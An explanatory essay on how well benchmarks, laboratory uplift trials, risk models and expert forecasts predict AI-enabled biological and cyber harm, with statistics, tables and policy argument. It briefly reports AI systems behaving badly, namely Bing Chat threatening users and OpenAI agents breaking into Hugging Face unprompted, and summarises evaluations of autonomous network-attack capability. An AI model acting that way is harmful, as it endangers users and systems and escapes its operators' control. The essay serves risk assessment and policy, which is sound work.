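In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested whether AI helps novices do physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use the internet alone or the internet plus AI. The participants worked in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had safety training but no instruction in the techniques, and had to work out for themselves which protocols and materials to use.

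The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing three tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from. The researchers turned off the models' safety classifiers, which might otherwise have blocked some answers.

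Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by about 2.6. Because only nine people succeeded, chance has a large effect on the ratio. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18.

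The trial was unlikely to detect a doubling of the completion rate. Suppose AI raised the rate from 6.6 to 13.2 percent, a difference of 6.6 percentage points. In groups of this size, the observed difference has a standard error of about 4.8 points. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, which requires an observed difference of about 1.645 standard errors, or 7.9 points. Because this exceeds the true difference, the trial would have detected the doubling only about 39 percent of the time. Successes were so rare that they used an exact test, which is stricter and lowers the chance to about 29 percent. Hong and colleagues put the chance of detecting a doubling of the odds at 36 percent.

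With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 for a statistically significant result. The researchers had planned for many more successes, assuming completion rates of 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks (the three core tasks plus two others). The clearest gain was in cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded with AI and 55 percent without, and those with AI finished about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues report that the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, though Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its own summary. Both counts are weaker evidence than they look, because anyone who reaches a late step has also completed the earlier ones, so a small early lead can carry through to the later steps.

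After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the main outcome's by coincidence.) This is probably the best single estimate from the trial, but they chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

The laboratory tasks are themselves surrogates for a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. They did the tasks separately instead of carrying one product through the whole process, and the virus in the study is easier to make than a dangerous one. But a real attacker could take longer than the study's eight weeks and might be better at using AI than the participants.

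### Did the benchmark fail?

Whether o3's score on the virology test was a false alarm depends on what people took the score to predict.

Novices probably gained less from AI in the laboratory than at the computer, at least with these models. The two studies used many of the same models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, and people without AI succeeded about 5 to 7 percent of the time in both. With AI, accuracy at the computer rose about 3.5 times, while the trial's interval for the gain on the core laboratory tasks ends at 2.62 times. The comparison is rough because the participants and tasks differed.

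The trial is much weaker evidence against a smaller gain. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold increase as an example of uplift that would raise safety concerns. Active Site's trial had about a 99 percent chance of detecting an increase that large, which meets their 95 percent standard. To meet that standard for a doubling, the trial would have needed about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as it had. Vaccaro and colleagues also say researchers should not treat a nonsignificant result as proof of safety unless the effect falls within limits set in advance. The trial's result would meet this condition if the limit were a fivefold increase, but not if it were a doubling.

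The most important claim behind a capability threshold is that models with higher scores give more uplift. The trial couldn't test this because participants in the AI group could switch between models from three companies, and the researchers compared the whole group with people who had no AI model. That comparison gives one estimate of uplift for all the models combined, but testing the claim requires separate estimates for models with different scores.

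The reason for the gap affects how long the result will hold. A common explanation is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which fits this explanation. But AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which takes a lot of hands-on skill. It did not help with assembling DNA, where 16 percent succeeded with AI and 18 percent without. Much of the difficulty in that task lies in choosing the right materials, and Hong and colleagues found that the models often suggested incorrect sequences and reagents.

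*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis for SecureBio and the research organization RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models. It found that the models had often given incorrect advice, including the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, and that a 2026 model recommends the correct fragments and method. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the trial's result may already be out of date. That would also mean the virology test measured troubleshooting, a skill many participants never got far enough to need.

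This explanation seems at least as good as the one based on tacit knowledge, but better advice is another surrogate, and nobody has shown that novices who receive it finish more of the work. People who used the models more didn't do better at cell culture, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong. SecureBio also developed the virology test, so it has some interest in showing that the models were at fault rather than the tests.

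A novice's manual skill may matter less as laboratories automate. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents in biology, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini wrote and ran a protocol that assembled DNA on a liquid-handling robot. This is a single demonstration with no success rate, but it shows one way a model could produce physical results without a skilled person.

### Trials with newer models

As of early November 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with 2026 models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a September review, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its evidence on laboratory uplift. Meanwhile, scores have kept rising, and Hindustan Times reports that the latest models score 55 to 61 percent on the virology test, about as well as teams of the best human virologists.

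The nearest thing to a new trial is a small study that Reflection, an AI developer, describes in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices used either Reflection's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3, to help them write a plan for reconstructing a virus. Reflection scored the plans on 14 points that a successful protocol should cover, and the plans written with Beam scored lower. The study compared the models only with each other, so it can't show how much either adds to a web search. It also involved no laboratory work. Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

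Developers are also making benchmarks that look more like laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 tasks in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that existing benchmarks, which use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. That is plausible, but even a realistic benchmark may not show how much a novice would gain from using the model.

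The lack of trials is partly due to how long they take. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. In a post published by METR, one of the trial's authors proposes running such trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that companies run on every model between trials. He accepts that this works only if companies can tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do for a model that people have already downloaded. He estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark. He thinks the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

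### Predicting uplift from scores

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to use past trials to predict the results of new ones. For each trial, an analyst would record the model's uplift ratio U (the result with AI divided by the result without it) and its scores B₁, B₂ and so on. She would then fit an equation such as

U = a + b₁B₁ + b₂B₂ + …

where a is a constant and the b's show how much uplift changes with each score. A developer could put a new model's scores into the equation and run a full trial only when the predicted uplift was too high, apart from occasional spot checks. This is essentially the test that cancer researchers used, with benchmark scores as the surrogate.

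The proposal is sensible, but there is very little data to fit. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of AI on harmful tasks, of which five report an uplift ratio, mostly for written plans. An equation with a constant and four scores will fit five ratios perfectly even if the scores are random numbers. The ratios also vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the model, and its benchmark scores can't explain that variation. When Anthropic had people draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon, its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a ratio of 2.1, but its next report gave 1.5 for the same model.

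The ratio can mislead when success is rare. If nobody succeeds without AI and somebody succeeds with it, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. But if the true success rate without AI is 2 percent, a control group of 76 people will have no successes about 22 percent of the time by chance. Trials should therefore also report the difference between the two success rates in percentage points.

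Vaccaro and colleagues don't say how well the equation must fit or how many trials it would need. They do say that results on a proxy task, a harmless task that stands in for a dangerous one, should explain more than 25 percent of the variation in results on similar tasks that the analyst didn't use for fitting. But their appendix recommends a minimum correlation of 0.25, a far weaker standard that corresponds to explaining about 6 percent of the variation.

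Suppose the equation has to meet the 25 percent standard with a single benchmark, which means a correlation r of 0.5 between score and uplift. The number of trials needed for a 95 percent chance of detecting that correlation, with a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, is approximately

n = ((1.96 + 1.645) / artanh r)² + 3

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. For r = 0.5 this gives about 46 trials, and for r = 0.25 about 202. These numbers are only enough to show that some relationship exists. Predicting uplift precisely would take more.

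They also assume that each trial measures uplift exactly, but the interval for Active Site's main outcome implies a typical error of a factor of about 1.8. If true uplift typically varies between models by a factor of 1.5, an invented but reasonable figure, even a benchmark that tracked true uplift perfectly would appear to explain only 31 percent of the variation in measured uplift, because the rest would be measurement error. The estimate that combines all five tasks has a smaller typical error, a factor of about 1.4.

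| Share of variation in true uplift that the score explains | Trials needed with no error | With the error of the five-task estimate | With the error of the main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | – | 15 | 36 |
| Half | 20 | 36 | 79 |
| A quarter | 46 | 79 | 164 |

At two trials a year with one model each, 36 trials would take 18 years and cost nearly $70 million. Researchers could go faster by testing several models in each trial. The METR post says that most of the costs are fixed and that adding another model is straightforward, though each extra group still needs participants. Five groups with different models would add five points to the graph, and including older, weaker models would make the slope easier to see. The points would not be fully independent because all five groups would share one control group. If that control group happened to do poorly, every model would look better.

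The combined five-task estimate also needs fewer than half as many trials as the main outcome. But completing one task is further from harm than completing the whole sequence. An analyst who uses the combined measure should check that the models that help most with single tasks also help most with the sequence.

Even with many trials, a new model will often score higher than every model in the data, so the equation has to predict beyond the range it was fitted on. A fair test would fit the equation to older models and predict uplift for the newest ones, or publish the predicted uplift for a new model before its trial starts. Either way, the test would compare the prediction's accuracy with that of assuming the same uplift as in the last trial.

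## Estimating harm that has not yet occurred

Estimating harm would take more than a perfect equation for uplift, because harm also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how often defenders stop them, and how much damage each successful attack does. There are no records of these numbers for attacks that nobody has carried out. Analysts can estimate each part of the harm separately or ask people for the probability of the whole event. Researchers have tried both for AI and can now check a few of the estimates against evidence.

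### A risk model in six steps

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a method that they developed at SaferAI, a research organization, from practices in nuclear power and finance. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each a combination of attacker, target and type of attack. Existing lists of these allow 560 combinations for cyberattacks, so analysts model only a few.
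2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate each factor for a world without AI, mostly from incident records and case studies.
4. Choose key risk indicators. In practice these are benchmarks that leading models have not yet mastered.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if a model reached a given level on the benchmark.
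6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges and calculates the harm.

An invented example shows the arithmetic, with the first two factors combined into a total number of attempts.

| Case | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Expected harm | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100 million | – |
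| With AI | 1,500 | 3% | $5 million | $225 million | $125 million |
| With AI, if success is really 4% | 1,500 | 4% | $5 million | $300 million | $200 million |

Raising the success rate by one percentage point increases AI's contribution by 60 percent, and a small disagreement about one step of the attack can produce that difference. Suppose the attack has four steps, which an attacker without AI completes 50, 40, 50 and 20 percent of the time. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 2 percent. If AI raises the rate for the last step to 30 percent, the overall rate becomes 3 percent, and if AI raises it to 40 percent, the overall rate becomes 4 percent. Two experts who differ by ten points about the last step will therefore differ by one point about the overall rate and by $75 million about the harm.

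Errors in the factors compound. Suppose the analyst is 90 percent sure that her estimates of attempts, success and damage are each within a factor of two of the true value. If the errors are independent, the product is within a factor of about 3.3 at the same confidence, so the 90 percent range around the $225 million estimate runs from about $68 million to $750 million. The low end is below the $100 million baseline, so she couldn't be confident that AI adds any harm.

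The factors may also affect each other. More criminals will probably try an attack that succeeds more often, but Murray and colleagues do not yet model this link. They also warn that their simulation covers uncertainty about average damage but not the rare, enormous losses that can account for most of that average. Suppose 999 in 1,000 successful attacks cost $1 million each and the other one costs $4 billion, which gives the same average of about $5 million. With 20 successful attacks a year, harm would total $20 million in about 49 years out of 50. An estimate of $100 million in expected annual harm would be correct, but it would look five times too high in nearly every year.

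### Asking experts for the numbers

The fifth step links a test score to real-world outcomes, and it is the step with the least supporting data. An expert might be told that a certain coding task is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and then asked how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to develop a given kind of malware. The expert answers this question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, each time giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and her confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts then discuss their answers and revise them separately. Each expert can spend up to a month of part-time work on one risk model.

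*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) used the method on nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Its indicators were Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated harm was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. But the researchers left out scenarios in which they expected AI to make little difference, so we can't infer from this result how many kinds of attack AI makes worse.

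Nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect in only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other scenarios, the estimates came from language models told to play cybersecurity specialists, and one human expert checked them for implausible values. In the ransomware scenario, which both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of total harm were lower. Their estimates also showed less uncertainty, which is a reason for caution because several experts simulated by one language model are likely to share its mistakes.

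The human experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their estimates also spread further apart as the benchmark tasks got harder, so they were least consistent for the most capable models, which a threshold is meant to identify. Some factors also had no suitable benchmark. For instance, neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so for the parts of an attack that require deception, the experts had to infer a model's ability from its hacking skill.

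Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve baseline probabilities before sending them to a cybersecurity expert, to check whether reviewers would notice errors. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one reviewer, and it shows that he could spot implausible numbers, not that the other nine were right. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. They publish the figures so that critics can identify which ones they dispute, which is an advantage over a threshold defined only as "significant" uplift.

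### A common threshold for cyberattacks

In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues used this approach to look for thresholds that all the leading companies could share. Their cyber estimate starts from a baseline of $500 billion a year, which they treat as correct only to an order of magnitude. They took the baseline from a study that reviewed 27 earlier estimates and scaled up a British business survey and an American survey of individuals to the whole world.

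The evidence on AI's abilities came from a 32-step simulated corporate network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test models. A run counts as complete only if the model finishes every step.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
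| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | About 11 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

GPT-4o had a tenth of the computing budget of the other models. The network is a good test of whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself, because evaluators can repeat the test under the same conditions. But it is a poor guide to how often criminals will succeed, since every run uses the same way in and a single network can't represent the variety of real ones. It also doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model or what their victims would lose.

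Chance can also strongly affect results from only ten runs. If GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were equally able, a gap at least as large as the observed 2 versus 6 complete attacks would occur about 17 percent of the time. An earlier evaluation of Mythos Preview recorded only 3. Anterola and colleagues put the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6 below 5 percent, but zero successes in ten runs are compatible with a rate as high as 26 percent. Results also depend on how much computing the models can use. Giving them ten times as much improved their performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of leveling off.

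Anterola and colleagues estimate from these inputs that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion of harm a year. Most of the intermediate values are their own assumptions: how the $500 billion divides among ten kinds of attack, how many more attacks AI would allow, how often they would succeed, and how much restricted access would reduce the harm. They acknowledge this and note that they chose the division to add up to $500 billion. About 73 percent of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which the simulated network doesn't test. The network's results mainly inform the estimate for more skilled criminal groups, so better measurements on the network would leave most of the $67.9 billion unchanged.

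Anterola and colleagues' strong claim is only that the added harm exceeds $1 billion a year. They take that figure from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than a yearly total. Even if the baseline were $100 billion instead of $500 billion, AI would add about $13.6 billion. This calculation accounts for uncertainty in the baseline but keeps their other assumptions, including that AI does nothing for defenders. They test that assumption by supposing that defensive AI cancels up to 75 percent of the added harm from simple attacks, which still leaves $30.7 billion. But defensive AI would also stop ordinary attacks. If it reduced the $500 billion baseline by 14 percent, it would offset all of the $67.9 billion that they estimate AI would add.

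The proposed threshold uses a model's rate of complete attacks rather than the dollar estimate. A model would trigger stronger safeguards once that rate is distinguishable from zero, on a fixed budget and with the number of runs set in advance. To guard against a lucky run, the lower end of the confidence interval must be above zero. But with the specified interval, a single complete attack meets this requirement, so it gives no protection. A model that succeeds 5 percent of the time also has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten runs, and so not triggering the safeguards.

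The first complete attack is a reasonable threshold for a warning, and it would have covered both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. However, Koessler and colleagues wanted a risk model to show how much capability is too much. The risk model here gives a reason the threshold matters but doesn't determine where to set it.

### Why there is no biological number

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons and declined to set a threshold. For cyberattacks, analysts can correct a bad estimate using breach reports and records of software flaws. For sophisticated biological attacks, experts can carefully estimate the number of attempts, their success rate and the deaths a successful attack would cause, but such attacks have been so rare in modern times that there are no comparable records to check these estimates against.

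Biology also has no equivalent of the simulated network. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers the whole process, still distinguishes between leading models, and has been validated outside one company. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to covering the process. They gave an uplift ratio of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance.

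Anterola and colleagues do not set a numerical threshold, but they suggest that a future one might be a doubling of the overall chance of success, provided that the gain comes from the stages that depend on physical work and materials. They reason that better information changes little while those stages remain hard, which is true of the absolute risk but not of the relative increase. If a plan has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success and AI raises the chance of completing the planning stage from 40 to 80 percent, the overall chance doubles to 2 in 100,000, however hard the other stages are. The threshold should therefore either count gains from planning or be defined by absolute risk.

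They were right not to publish a number for biology, because it would have looked as reliable as the cyber figure despite having much less evidence to support it.

### Conditional forecasts

Other researchers have asked people to estimate the biological risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records. The participants estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then made a conditional forecast for each of 13 possible AI capabilities, estimating the same chance if AI gained that capability first.

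The median expert put the risk at 0.3 percent. Assuming AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the median estimate rose to 1.5 percent. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that the median respondent didn't expect AI to match such a team until after 2030. The researchers then found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

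The extra risk in a conditional forecast isn't necessarily risk that the capability would cause. An expert who learns that AI has matched top virologists may raise her estimate because she infers that AI is also improving faster than she thought in every other respect.

The answers also seem inconsistent. When the experts assumed that AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25 percent, slightly lower than for the test score. The difference may not be real, but one would expect a much higher risk in the influenza scenario, because giving that many people a dangerous laboratory skill is a far larger change than a high score on a written test. The experts may have recognized that each scenario was alarming without distinguishing much between them.

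They were more hopeful about safeguards. In the influenza scenario, their median estimate fell from 1.25 to 0.4 percent when they assumed that companies protected their models against attempts to bypass restrictions and that the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

Researchers can partly check conditional forecasts without waiting for an epidemic. If the forecasts correctly describe what people would believe once the condition is met, their ordinary forecasts should then move to match. Months after o3's result, the institute asked a panel of 77 people almost the same question about 2028, with a slightly broader definition that also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3 percent, rather than the conditional forecast of 1.5 percent. The panel included different kinds of people, and some may not have known about o3 or may have doubted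 the result. Still, the earlier conditional forecasts poorly predicted what a similar group would believe once the capability arrived. People may overstate how much a development would change their minds when a question mentions only that development.

### From a trial result to an annual risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) combines a risk model with expert judgment. The model covers attacks by one to five people that cause an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Its six factors are the number of people with a given level of training, the share who could make a virus, the share defenses would stop, the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths.

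He then supposes that, in a randomized trial, AI enables an additional 10 percent of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and that a panel of experts judges the AI's attack plans satisfactory. Without further safeguards, his estimate of the annual risk rises from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, and his estimate of expected deaths from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Part of the increase comes from his assumption that easier methods would tempt more people, doubling the share of science graduates who would try from about 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

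His estimate of the higher risk is very uncertain. Its 90 percent interval runs from 0.15 percent, which is also his central estimate without AI, to 13 percent. His 1.0 percent figure is the median. The distribution stretches much further upward than downward, so its mean is higher, perhaps 2.5 percent, and someone weighing costs should use the mean.

Six experts and five experienced forecasters reviewed the work and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1 percent without the AI capabilities and 0.6 percent with them. These are close to Righetti's figures, but the reviewers had seen his analysis, and people's estimates tend to stay near a number they have just read. The Forecasting Research Institute also helped with his survey, so its own results are not fully independent support for his. The two studies also estimate the risk of different events, since the institute counts only larger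 epidemics but doesn't limit them to attacks by a few individuals.

### How the forecasters did

Forecasters' predictions about the Active Site laboratory trial could be checked within months. Before the results were known, the institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what share of novices would complete all three core tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares their answers with the outcome.

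| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters came closest to the completion rates, virologists were furthest away, and biosecurity experts were in between. Parry and colleagues suggest that skill in forecasting may matter more here than knowledge of the subject. The ratios suggest a different reading. Virologists greatly overestimated what novices could do with either set of tools, perhaps because the work is routine for them, but their medians imply the smallest relative benefit from AI. On the question the trial was designed to answer, they may have been closest. (The ratio of two medians can differ from the typical forecaster's own ratio, so this is only suggestive.)

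Chance in the trial can't explain the main error. If AI had enabled 16 percent of novices to finish, as the median superforecaster expected, the probability of four or fewer successes out of 77 would have been about 0.4 percent. At the whole panel's 27 percent, it would have been far smaller. But chance could easily explain the differences between groups of forecasters. None of the comparisons Parry and colleagues report was significant at the 5 percent level, and when they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the three groups kept the same order in just over three-quarters of the samples.

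All the forecasts were about a single trial, however many people made them. If the laboratory had been slightly easier to work in, or the trial had lasted twelve weeks instead of eight, completion rates might have been higher in both groups and the virologists' forecasts would have been more accurate. Ranking the groups of forecasters properly would take several trials with different tasks and models. The result refutes the median forecasts for these novices and these AI models, but it doesn't show that the same forecasters are wrong about epidemics, because most of what determines an epidemic was outside the laboratory.

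Together, the trial and o3's score show that forecasters can err in opposite directions at neighboring links. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a test, and they overestimated how much it would help novices in the laboratory. Raising every risk estimate to correct the first error would have made the second worse.

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again, now knowing the trial's result. Their median estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Among the 15 who had predicted the trial best, the median fell from 0.18 to 0.10 percent. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen one another's answers, so some may have just followed the group.

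A small change was reasonable because the definition of human-caused outbreaks included laboratory accidents, which don't depend on what novices can do with AI, and the trial tested models that would be long out of date by 2028. The forecasters still treated uplift as relevant. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25 percent succeeded with AI and 5 percent without it, they gave a median risk of 0.7 percent. They also predicted that 7 percent of novices with AI would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11 percent in 2030. A new trial could test those predictions.

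### Probabilities without a reference class

Many people object to putting any number on such risks, and regard an estimate such as 0.3 percent as an opinion stated with false precision. A probability usually comes from a reference class, a set of similar past cases in which someone has counted how often the event occurred. Conflict researchers have data on thousands of country-years, but no such class exists for an epidemic that one person causes with an AI model's help. An analyst could instead count all terrorist attacks, all attempts to make biological weapons, or all technologies that people feared would help terrorists, and would get a different estimate from each.

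The historical record can't provide a good test of the estimate soon, either. Rejecting an annual risk of 1.5 percent at the usual 5 percent significance level would require about 200 years without such an epidemic. Righetti acknowledges that experts using similar models of nuclear terrorism have reached very different conclusions, and that checking forecasts of rare events against the past provides little information.

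Many links in the chain have reference classes, or experiments can provide them. Righetti's model depends partly on how many people have scientific training, which is documented. His first condition was that AI would enable another 10 percent of science graduates to make a complex virus. In the Active Site trial, the 95 percent interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points lower with AI to 7 points higher. The participants were not quite the people he had in mind, but the tasks were easier than making influenza virus. Mid-2025 models are therefore unlikely to have met his condition, and a reader can revise the risk estimate without waiting for an attack.

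Murray and colleagues want to routinely publish predictions before uplift trials begin. They also propose comparing their cyber models with data from security companies. One of their models predicts that once AI masters BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more ransomware attacks that both lock and steal data, enough for security companies to notice. If no such increase follows, the model is probably wrong. An increase would be weaker evidence that the model is right, because something else may have caused it.

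Testing links one at a time can still miss dependencies between them. Suppose 10 percent of people can complete one step of an attack and 10 percent can complete another. If the two skills are unrelated, 1 percent can do both, but if the same people have both skills, 10 percent can. Separate tests of the two steps would give the same results in either case. Active Site avoided this problem for its three core tasks by counting people who completed all three as its main outcome.

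Analysts can also leave out a whole chain. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their way of choosing scenarios favors familiar kinds of attack over new ones, such as attacks by AI agents acting for themselves. In December 2025 they thought this bias was probably acceptable for the next 12 months. Seven months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human attacker. The damage was small, so the episode doesn't prove that they left out much of the risk, but checking every link in their nine models would not have revealed the missing chain.

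The number of people who would try to cause harm is the hardest link to test, and uplift trials can't measure it. Righetti estimates that about 0.3 people a year would try for every million with doctorates in laboratory biology, and that the rate is much lower for everyone else. If these rates are all too high or too low by a factor of ten, his risk estimate is off by the same factor, and better laboratory evidence won't correct that.

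## How much validation each use of an indicator needs

Legislators and companies have to decide what to do about new models long before anyone can test every link between an indicator and harm. How much testing an indicator needs first depends on the decision it is used for. A useless indicator does little damage if it only makes a company file a report, but it could waste the whole cost of training a model if it keeps that model off the market.

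### Acting before the evidence is in

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several calls for strong evidence and then argues against them. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California AI bill in 2024, he wrote that the state's approach had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress who opposed the bill said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The investor Martin Casado wanted no new rules until researchers understood AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a milder position, asking for a high standard of evidence only when a policy is "highly committal".

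The best reason for this caution is that bad rules are slow to fix. Bengio and colleagues point out that major laws take years to draft, negotiate and implement, while the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month. If a legislature bases costly duties on a weak proxy, it may be unable to change them until long after the proxy has stopped working.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased toward finding no problem, partly because companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the behavior but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers they notice, because an opponent could use the documents in court. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and nine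 successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28 percent per flight.

Whether waiting helps depends on why the evidence is missing. Bengio and colleagues blame gaps in scientific understanding, information that companies withhold, market pressure to release models quickly, and slow institutions. Researchers will eventually fill some of the scientific gaps. But a company with no reason to publish its safety data this year will probably have none next year either, so people who wait for those data may wait indefinitely.

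Casper and colleagues also compare the demand for more evidence with the tobacco industry's tactics in the 1960s. This comparison is weaker because policymakers in that case were ignoring evidence they already had. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes tobacco companies drowning out research that had linked smoking to lung cancer. The ozone layer is a better precedent because scientists predicted the damage before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

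The California report falls between the two sides. It counts modeling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence, and argues that people can know a nuclear weapon would do great harm without seeing one explode. That is true because physicists can calculate the energy released. No theory of similar quality links a benchmark score to deaths or financial losses, so a simulation of AI-enabled harm deserves much less trust.

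### What both sides would accept

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, much as a food regulator might ban an ingredient. Process regulation limits how developers go about their work, much as a food regulator might require nutrition labels. Casper and colleagues accept that poor understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing information. They use this argument to defend compute thresholds for registering models, adding that a badly chosen threshold would at worst make some companies do unnecessary paperwork.

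Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including registration, risk assessments by outsiders, reports on how people use a model after release, and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani's side wants many of the same measures. He was a lead writer of the California report, which recommends that companies publish more about their safety practices, that the law protect outside researchers who test models in good faith, and that governments collect reports of harm. Casper and colleagues object that the milestones in his 2024 article, such as a taxonomy of risks, are too vague for anyone to tell when policymakers have met them.

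So the two sides disagree less than their rhetoric suggests, but whether a rule governs process or substance doesn't determine how much evidence it needs. Active Site's laboratory trial cost about $1.9 million. A law requiring such a trial for every new model, for example, would be a process rule, but many small developers couldn't afford to comply.

Comparing costs directly works better. Suppose that 1 in 100 models above a compute threshold will cause $100 million in harm unless the developer restricts it, and that restricting a model costs $2 million. Restricting every model would cost $2 million per model and prevent an average loss of only $1 million. Now suppose a $100,000 test flags 90 percent of the harmful models and 10 percent of the harmless ones. If regulators require the test and restrict only the flagged models, the average cost per model is $100,000 for testing, $216,000 for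 restrictions and $100,000 for the harm the test misses. The total of $416,000 is less than half the $1 million average loss from doing nothing. In this example, the compute threshold is a good enough indicator to justify testing a model, but not restricting it.

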